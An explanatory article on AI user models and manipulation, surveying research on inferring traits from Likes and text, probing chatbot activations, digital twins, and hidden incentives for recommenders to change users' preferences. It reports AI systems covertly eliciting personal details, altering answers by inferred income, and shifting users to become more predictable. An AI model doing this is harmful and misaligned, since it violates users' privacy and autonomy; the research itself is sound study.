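# Psychological models of users and the manipulation of human values and preferences

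## What is a model of a user, and when does influence become manipulation?

A user model is whatever a computer system stores or infers about a particular person that lets it predict how that person will respond. Online shops, social networks, search engines and chatbots keep such models, mostly to fit their services to each user. The same information can also help to change the person. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI safety researchers disagree about when such a change is objectionable and how to prevent it.

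Suppose an assistant's conversations with a man show that he is lonely and worries about money. The assistant could use this information to help him, by suggesting a free debt-advice service and a nearby walking club, or to sell him something, by offering a high-interest loan late in the evening after a bad day. Over some months, it could also change what he wants. If the assistant is always available and its replies are always warm, he may come to prefer evenings with it to evenings with friends, and pay to keep using it.

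Selling to people at such moments is plausible. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenage users felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements, but it did not deny that it could. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe this episode in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* and say it is easy to imagine banks similarly targeting financially desperate people with high-interest loans.

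### User models and general human models

To time the loan offer well, the assistant needs both facts about this man and some grasp of how lonely people with money worries tend to react. The second is a general human model, which is knowledge of how people in general think, feel and behave. Human modelling means forming or using either kind of model, whether a designer built it in or it arose as a by-product of training.

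A system can exploit a psychological tendency without having a model of the user. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A hospital chatbot that always gave the survival figure would exploit this tendency while holding no information about the patient. A system can also model a user without representing their psychology. A film service may predict very well that one subscriber finishes Danish crime series and abandons comedies, yet contain nothing about boredom or grief. *Mind Modeling* (2026) points out that the hidden variables in ordinary user models are usually abstractions that serve a single prediction task. The paper proposes a system that instead keeps explicit, revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions.

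Deleting someone's profile removes a user model but leaves the general human model intact, and a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet has a good general model. Likewise, an experiment that gives personal data to one chatbot and withholds it from another tests only the user model, since both chatbots have the same general knowledge of people.

The oldest form of user model is the stored profile, a record with entries such as age, income and purchases. These profiles often contain thousands of data points per person, according to Susser and colleagues. Recommender systems, which choose which videos, posts or products to show, often instead keep a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each user and a list of the same length for each item. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a high total predicts a click. Training adjusts the numbers until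 the predictions fit past clicks, and no single number has to match a recognisable trait.

Chatbots also store information about their users. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved items and a year later gained a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories automatically. The 2026 version shows users a summary that they can read and correct. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request, though the researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" or "store" and could have missed some phrased differently. About half the entries (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*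 (2026) found a similar share of unrequested memories, with about 95% of 7,051 memory updates made automatically.

Some user models last only as long as a conversation. A language model, the text-predicting program inside a chatbot, forms estimates about the user from what they write and stores them in the numbers it computes while processing the text. These estimates can affect the answer even when they are wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read and overwrite them. In the paper's illustration, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low shifts the travel recommendations towards cheaper options.

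### What influence can change

Suppose the man sees the loan offer. It might change a belief, meaning something he takes to be true, such as what the loan costs per month. It might change his attitude to borrowing, meaning how favourably he views it. A preference is what he wants or would choose from the options he has, such as taking the loan rather than asking his brother. A value is a more lasting standard by which he judges his own wants, such as owing nothing to anyone. A change in one of these need not change the others. He may learn that the loan is cheap and still not want it, or take it and think less of himself for being in debt.

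Experiments with chatbots mostly measure attitudes soon after exposure. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and record how far their views move, often on a scale from 0 to 100. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of this type with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, finance or health topic on the scale, exchanged at least five turns with the model, and rated their view again. In two further tasks, the researchers asked them for a commitment in principle and for a commitment of money. The researchers call the change in ratings belief change, although a position between 0 and 100 on a public policy is closer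 to an attitude.

One reason for the short time span is ethical. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users of manipulation, measures short-term belief shift and stresses that researchers must avoid probes that do users long-term harm. Experiments therefore supply the least evidence about a slow change in what someone wants or values, the change in the example that would matter most to the man's life.

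A shift on the scale also doesn't show whether a participant responded to good evidence, a manipulative cue, or both, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy."

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly, means changing someone's beliefs or attitudes through communication. Rational persuasion is a narrower and more respectable kind, in which people receive reasons they can inspect and reject. Coercion restricts a person's options until only one is acceptable. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut and colleagues class manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, while Simon contrasts the two, but they differ largely in vocabulary. The harder dispute is over what makes an influence manipulative.

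One long-standing answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the pure case, if it worked as people imagine, because it would change behaviour without any deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that this definition is too narrow, since guilt trips and exaggerated sales talk work on people who are thinking. But a definition that included every non-rational influence would also cover graphic warnings about smoking, or dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a version that avoids both problems. On his account, the manipulator uses a person's reasoning in order to make it respond inadequately to the reasons the person really has. It remains unclear whether those reasons are moral, prudential, or the ones the person would recognise.

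Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. "Covertly" means that the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This definition suits digital technology, because few users know why a particular post or offer reached them at a particular moment. It fits less well when a teenager nags for a new phone, which looks manipulative even though the parent knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues answer that open tempting or guilting is usually a failed attempt at concealment, and that once people notice an influence they can weigh it like any other. This answer does little to explain why nagging looks manipulative, because nobody tries to hide nagging.

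Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition fits the teenager's case better. He defines manipulation as any attempt to influence behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and a parent's limited patience is a weakness. But the definition doesn't explain what these two rather different methods have in common. Robert Noggle has recently suggested that both induce a mistake. Other philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

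Whether or not "exploiting weakness" is a good definition of manipulation, the idea shows what a manipulator has to know. Nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as being swayed by the first price mentioned in a negotiation, and a general model of people is enough to exploit these. Other weaknesses are specific to one person, such as a private fear or an unpaid bill, and finding them takes a model of that user.

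### Reward, policy and feedback

Most of these accounts are about human manipulators, so applying them to AI requires some vocabulary from machine learning. A policy is the rule that determines a system's output from its input. A recommender's policy maps a viewing history to the next video, and a chatbot's maps the conversation so far to the next words. Reward is a number that the training process assigns to results, and the system need not want or enjoy it. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy to make outputs with higher reward more likely. Systems that learn only to predict use a loss instead, which is a measure of error that training reduces.

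The score often comes from people. For a recommender, it may be clicks or minutes watched. For chatbots, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions become the reward. These scores measure attention or approval, and reflect whether the user is better off only when that affects what people click on, watch or rate highly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions that chatbots may sound authoritative even when wrong because raters approved of the tone.

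Their paper covers manipulation that designers did not intend, and describes it by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so would raise its reward or lower its loss during training. It may still not act on that incentive because it lacks the data or capacity, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone without any incentive. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate reliable patterns from accidents, and makes no claim about a machine's mind or moral status. Researchers have no agreed test for intent.

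Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance counts. Judging harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. For a recommender, the alternative could be posts in date order, a competitor's service or no platform at all, and choosing among these is partly a value judgement. Covert influence also need not be harmful. For example, changing the default on an organ-donor form works through inertia, and many people would call the result good.

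### Two hard cases

Someone who does not want a friend to board a plane can tell the friend about real, recent air crashes. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that manipulation does not require falsehood. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives a stricter analysis of arguments that are true but selective. Suppose a persuader tries to convince a listener of a claim that the persuader sincerely thinks is true and well supported, but deliberately leaves out a known fact because the listener might count it as evidence against the claim. If the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission, Breakey argues, the persuader has manipulated and probably wronged the listener, even if the claim is correct.

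Much selective presentation is not manipulation. A speaker who is short of time may lead with the strongest points, and everyone expects a salesperson or a barrister to give one side. Breakey's conditions concern a human persuader's beliefs and motives, but the test of expectations also applies quite well to software. If the man in the example takes his assistant for a neutral adviser, and its advice on consolidating his debts omits a true drawback because users who hear of it tend to decline, he has reason to complain. He would have much less reason if a clearly labelled advertisement left out the same drawback. The bypassing account has trouble explaining this case, because he reasons soundly from the information he has, and the only weakness the assistant exploits is ordinary trust. Covertness explains the case best, because he can see everything the assistant tells him but not how it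 chose what to include.

In the DeepMind studies, the control group read information cards instead of chatting, and those cards also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what conversation with a model adds to one-sided information, not the effect of the one-sidedness itself.

The second case is a recommender with no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever increases purchases or time on the platform. It could settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person used them, although nobody chose them. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, so it excludes the algorithm acting alone. Michael Klenk would count it as manipulation, which Klenk defines as influence exerted without regard for whether it shows people genuine reasons. Another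 option is to blame the designers for taking too little care.

Of the four features, this recommender has an incentive and operates largely out of sight, while the harm depends on the baseline. The fourth feature is intent, which Carroll and colleagues hesitate to drop because a single harmful recommendation made while the system was trying things at random would then count as manipulation. They are equally wary of calling all intentional influence manipulation. For example, a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises changes what students believe by design, and must do so to be useful.

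Intention matters for assigning blame. It matters less for prevention, because a person whom a ranking algorithm has drawn into a spending habit is harmed whether or not the algorithm intended it, and developers can change the reward without deciding whether it did. But intent in Carroll and colleagues' thin sense helps with prediction. If developers block one way of influencing a person, a system that selects its outputs by their expected effect on that person may find another. A system that has only learned by chance a behavior that earns reward is less likely to do so.

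In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant proposed that safety researchers put more effort into advanced AI that works without modelling people. One of their reasons was that a system with accurate models of humans is close in design to one that uses such models to manipulate people. The questions are whether developers can keep these models out of a capable system and whether doing so would make manipulation meaningfully less likely.

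## How much can an AI system infer about a person's mind?

Whether developers can keep a capable system from modeling people depends partly on where its models of them come from. The data ranges from clicks and purchases to a few paragraphs of someone's writing, and it yields different kinds of knowledge. A system may correctly infer a woman's age and politics but still fail to usefully predict how she would react to a particular appeal.

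### Tastes from clicks

A recommender system's vector for a user starts out meaningless and becomes informative as the system corrects its prediction errors. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains the method using the example of a viewer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating across all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to rate films 0.3 stars below average, so a first estimate of his rating is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

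The estimate so far ignores Joe's tastes, which the vectors add. Systems of this type might use 20 to 100 numbers per user, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Joe's numbers are (0.5, −1.0) and the film's are (0.2, 0.6). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × 0.6 = −0.5, which lowers the prediction to 3.4 stars.

Joe then gives the film 4 stars, so the prediction was 0.6 too low. Training multiplies this error by a small step size and by each of the film's numbers, then adds the results to Joe's matching numbers. It updates the film's numbers in the same way, using Joe's. With a step size of 0.1, Joe's vector becomes (0.512, −0.964), the film's becomes (0.23, 0.54), and the prediction rises to about 3.5. A full system also adjusts the averages and penalises large numbers, and it repeats the step for every rating it has.

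Many services record clicks but have few ratings. The system can then give each item a second vector and describe a user by adding up the vectors of everything they clicked on, watched or bought. It treats a click as weak evidence of liking and gives more weight to repeated behaviour.

People can interpret some of the resulting numbers. In the Netflix data, the most important one separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious dramas with strong female leads. Koren and colleagues also let a user's vector change over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Their equation tracks such changes but has no term for how the recommendations contributed to them.

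### Traits from Likes

A vector that summarises someone's clicks can also predict traits unrelated to films. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed this for 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook Likes, about 170 each, and took psychological tests. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers used a close relative of the recommender technique to condense a table of 55,000 Likes into 100 numbers per person, then predicted each person's traits from those numbers.

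Given two men, one gay and one heterosexual, the model told them apart 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for African American and white users and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Telling two people apart is easier than finding the members of a small minority in a whole population, where even a fairly accurate model wrongly flags many people.

Personality was harder to predict. Psychologists usually measure it by five traits, known as the Big Five, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found that the correlation between digital traces and these traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions would not help identify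 who scores higher, and 1 would mean a perfect match. At 0.40, predictions account for about 16% of the differences between people. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar correlation for income, of up to 0.43, among 2,623 Americans.

### Personal facts from ordinary text

Language models can infer personal details from ordinary text, without a table of Likes or special training. In an example based on real comments, a Reddit user complains of always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

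Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well language models could guess personal attributes from 5,814 comments on 520 Reddit profiles. They labelled the writers by hand for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its top three guesses did in 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%), less well on age (78.3%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that GPT-4 cost 1/100 as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

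These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not with verified facts about the writers. The comments also came from forums likely to contain personal details, and the researchers scored only attributes that a labeller was at least quite certain about, so an average commenter probably reveals less.

A chatbot can also draw such details out of a user. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly finding out the user's location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. Real people may be more or less guarded than these simulated users.

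By late 2026, models could often identify a writer from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models that had no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended on how familiar the model was with the writer. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by moderately familiar writers, and none of the 91 by writers it didn't know.

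Training on the internet gives a language model knowledge of particular prolific writers as well as of people in general. The model may therefore have information about such a writer even in a new chat with no stored profile. People who write less can also be identified. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a process that links pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real identities, using only publicly available models and standard tools.

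Inferring personality from text remains less reliable than inferring a person's city. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions from interviews with 518 adults, about 3,000 words each, with the results of a ten-question personality test. When simply asked for scores, GPT-5 mini gave weak and inconsistent results. After further training on other participants' interviews and scores, GPT-4.1 mini reached a correlation of 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness in the better of two runs. The sample combined firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, students and others, and these groups had answered different interview questions. If their average scores also differed, the model could have gained some of its accuracy by identifying the group.

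Everyday chats support similar guesses. Someone who asks for help with a sick-leave email hasn't described their job, their relationship with their manager or their general health, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to have it. The researchers distinguish inferences from memories, which are stored facts that the user supplied. Users who can read and correct a list of saved memories may therefore still not see what a system could infer from it.

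Sensors may give an AI system information about people beyond what they write. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot heart rate and pupil size data from 24 participants wearing a virtual-reality headset. In a preliminary test, the chatbot's replies changed visibly when it received such signals and was told to use them. The researchers stress that this does not show that the chatbot inferred emotions accurately.

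### Reading and changing a user model inside a chatbot

A language model that can guess a user's age on request may not use that guess when the user asks about something else. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the model's internal computations. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property from these activations. A probe usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. The probe is separate from the language model and does not alter it.

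Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They lacked real conversations with reliable labels, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users with assigned attributes. They added an unfinished sentence about the user's attribute to each conversation and trained the probe on the activations at that sentence's last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the model was inferring something not obvious from the words alone. But simulated users probably show their age or class more plainly than real ones.

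Even a probe that inferred a user's traits perfectly from the model's activations wouldn't show that the model uses that information. For example, spelling mistakes may correlate with less schooling, and a probe could detect traces of them that don't influence the answer. Researchers can test for influence directly with an intervention, in which they change the activations but not the user's words and check whether the answer changes.

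For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. While the model answered each question, they shifted the activations in ten layers towards one value of the attribute, such as high socioeconomic status. They then repeated the question with a shift towards the opposite value. GPT-4 compared the two answers and correctly matched them to the shifts that produced them for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

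Chen and colleagues trained the probes behind this result on activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These probes identified the attributes slightly less accurately than the original probes but changed the chatbot's answers more reliably (the original probes succeeded 80% to 93% of the time). The pattern of activations that best reveals an attribute is therefore not necessarily the one that most influences what the chatbot writes.

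Some of the changes were troubling. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who got this answer would have no way of knowing that an estimate of their income had influenced it.

The experiment covered four demographic attributes but not fears, beliefs or weaknesses. The researchers also chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on these attributes and deliberately altered the activations, so the results don't show how much a user model affects ordinary answers.

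Probing also works on newer types of model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a Qwen model that carries a running summary of the text in its internal state. A predictor given less than 0.2% of the numbers in that state, and none of the text, estimated the ages of 300 authors in a synthetic dataset with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age.

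### Simulating one person

Developers can give a language model extensive material about someone and ask it to answer as that person would, rather than estimate separate attributes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and took it again two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. The researchers withheld the questions they were testing and removed those that overlapped substantially with the interview.

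| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Adding demographic details predicted people's answers almost no better than always guessing the most common answer. With the interview and other survey answers, the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic result and people's consistency with their own answers. The content of the interview mattered more than its phrasing, since a bullet-point summary still gave 68.7% accuracy. The simulation often had to combine a fact about the person with general knowledge. For instance, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no workplace supervisor to report on.

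People's choices about money were harder to predict. In five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the best-informed simulation was off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from participants' answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, they compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between simulated and real answers, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic details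 and 0.734 for the same language model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 from demographics. One method can have a higher correlation than another without being more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic simulation predicts 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point per person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

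Peng and colleagues' results differ from Park's partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Peng's team calculated them across people for each question, which tests whether a simulation can tell individuals apart. They note that Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, and a simulation can do well on that measure by knowing how most people answer, with very little knowledge of the individual. This would explain why, in the current version of Park's paper, demographic simulations reached a correlation of 0.73 for Big Five traits even though their average error was no lower than if everyone had been given the sample average.

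The rest of the gap may come from differences in what the tests asked people to do and in the models used. The General Social Survey asks mostly about lasting circumstances and attitudes, many of which come up in a life story, while Peng's team used many unfamiliar tasks. Peng's team also relied mainly on GPT-4.1, although several other models did no better. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests with their own data, the combined simulation's answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time. Peng's twins were closer to the generic simulation than to the person.

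Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several open models on the dataset that Peng's team used to build its twins. Accuracy across 17 tasks was between 68% and 72%, but correlations on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. A system with hours of relevant material about a person seems able to simulate that person's survey attitudes well, but this does not extend to everything one might want to predict.

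### Predicting what a message will do

Predicting a person's response is harder than predicting their traits, and predicting the effect of a message on them is harder still. Models infer many demographic facts about as well as a careful reader does, and they predict responses with mixed success, as with the digital twins. To choose a message for its effect on someone, a system must estimate how that person's response would differ with and without the message. Nobody can observe both responses from one person at the same moment, so there is little data for learning individual effects.

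The changes in opinion that a message might cause are also small compared with the errors. An accuracy of 0.748 means that a twin misses by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, while a message might move a person's view only from 50 to 53. A simulation could still detect that change if its predictions with and without the message had nearly the same error, because the errors would cancel, but good accuracy on single answers does not guarantee that the errors will match.

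Average effects across a group are easier to predict. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The best-informed simulations ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically overestimated their size by a factor of 4.9. Simulations built from demographic details overestimated it by a factor of 8.2, and showed a significant effect in one experiment where the participants had shown none. Five experiments is a small sample, and the researchers chose ones likely to have detectable effects. They say that predicting effects even for small subgroups needs more testing, so it is still unknown how well a simulation could identify the individuals a message would influence.

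Simulations are particularly poor at reproducing human error. Zhang and Ma checked 16 effects from classic psychology experiments, and their models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one experiment, people are given an arbitrary number before they estimate how many African countries there are, which normally pulls their estimates towards that number. The number had little effect on the simulations, and one model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but the simulated people refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

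Many accounts of manipulation rely on weaknesses of this kind, and a model that fails to imitate a weakness may still be able to exploit it. For example, a model that ignores an arbitrary number when simulating a customer can still open a sales pitch with a high price. Persuasion experiments can test whether knowledge of the individual adds much to such general tactics. A system that keeps whatever works, like the hypothetical recommender described earlier, may not need to forecast effects at all.

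## Why would a system trained to predict users end up changing them?

A recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by learning more about what its users like, or by making recommendations that change the users so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in the data a system receives that its own outputs have caused.

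Some shifts in a system's data have outside causes, as when a crash-prediction program trained on summer data encounters snowy roads in winter. Auto-induced shifts, which the system itself causes, are sometimes welcome. A good collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake and so prevent the crash it predicted. The designers of a news recommender, however, usually want better predictions about the readers they have, and they can't tell from the score whether the system got better at predicting those readers or made them more predictable.

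A news service's data may shift because it has different readers or because the same readers want different things. Suppose half its readers click only on football and the other half click on almost anything. If the service shows mostly football, the readers with broad tastes may leave, and the service's predictions will improve although nobody's tastes have changed. This is covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. Predictions will also improve if those readers stay and, after months of football, click on little else. This is concept shift, a change in how a given reader responds, and it involves a change in what that reader wants.

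### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if the algorithm would learn it with enough capacity and training. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way, which it may not do even when the incentive is revealed.

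Hidden incentives are common in machine learning. A model would score better on its final test if it had memorised the answers, and developers hide this incentive by keeping the test questions out of the training data. In the football example, the algorithm has an incentive to drive away readers with broad tastes because they are harder to predict. That incentive stays hidden if the algorithm learns only from whether it predicted each click correctly, because it then gets no signal about how today's recommendation affects who visits next week.

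Even when an incentive is hidden from a system, the behaviour may still occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

When a system does not pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the system failed to exploit it. The researchers therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its algorithm revealed.

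### A prediction test

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step, and the researchers measure its squared error. Both numbers average 0, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected error at that step. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second, the first will be exactly 0 at the next step.

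Suppose σ² is also 1. A program that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If it instead predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its expected error on that number rises to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but its error on the first number falls to 0 from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25 per step. The worse prediction of the second number adds about 0.25 to the error but makes the first number predictable, which lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

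Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy because it doesn't take into account the reduction in error at the next step. After each step, it works out how a slightly different prediction would have changed the error at that step, then adjusts the prediction to reduce that error. If the program predicts *p* for the second number, the expected error is 1 + *p*², which has a slope of 2*p*, so training pushes *p* back towards 0.

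### A game against one's own past

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, whatever the previous move was, but it lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Steady defection therefore earns −1/2 per step, while steady cooperation earns 0.

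The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because cooperating in this test means accepting a lower reward now for a more favourable situation later. A recommender would do the same if it showed people less suitable items now to make them more predictable.

### How short-sighted training can fail

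Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this extra layer of selection, learners often failed both tests, even though the error measure and the rewards had not changed. They failed more often when the population was large and the intervals were short.

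Selection can reward cooperation without comparing results over a longer period. The researchers scored each learner only on the last step of an interval, and learners cooperated even when an interval was a single step. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, which raises its current reward.

For example, in a group of five learners, all cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defection and earns 1/2. Selection then replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of the defector. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because its own previous move was a defection, while the new copy earns 1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace the defectors with cooperators.

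Optimising reward over more than one step can also reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

Q-learning sometimes failed this test without any outer layer. It keeps an average of the rewards received after each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But when a learner has been cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, so its average for cooperating stays close to 0. Its average for defecting falls whenever it defects twice in a row. In the failed runs, the two averages remained almost equal and the learner cooperated most of the time.

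This happened in 3 of the 5 runs in the paper's main text and in 10 of 30 overall. The researchers also had to contrive the start by giving the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without this, Q-learning always learned to defect.

These failures matter because some safety proposals rely on short-sighted training. *MONA* (2025), for example, proposes training an agent only on the reward for its next action, to prevent it from learning multi-step ways of cheating. The unit tests show that setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

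People can also supply the outer layer of selection. A company might run several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the best figures. Those figures include the effects of any change in the users, so the company may select a version that changed its users. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but it resembles population-based training.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training compares learners with each other, so a learner that helps another reduces its own chance of being copied. In most settings, context swapping brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping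 also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

### A toy news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a reader, favoring loyal types. The recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article based on their interests.

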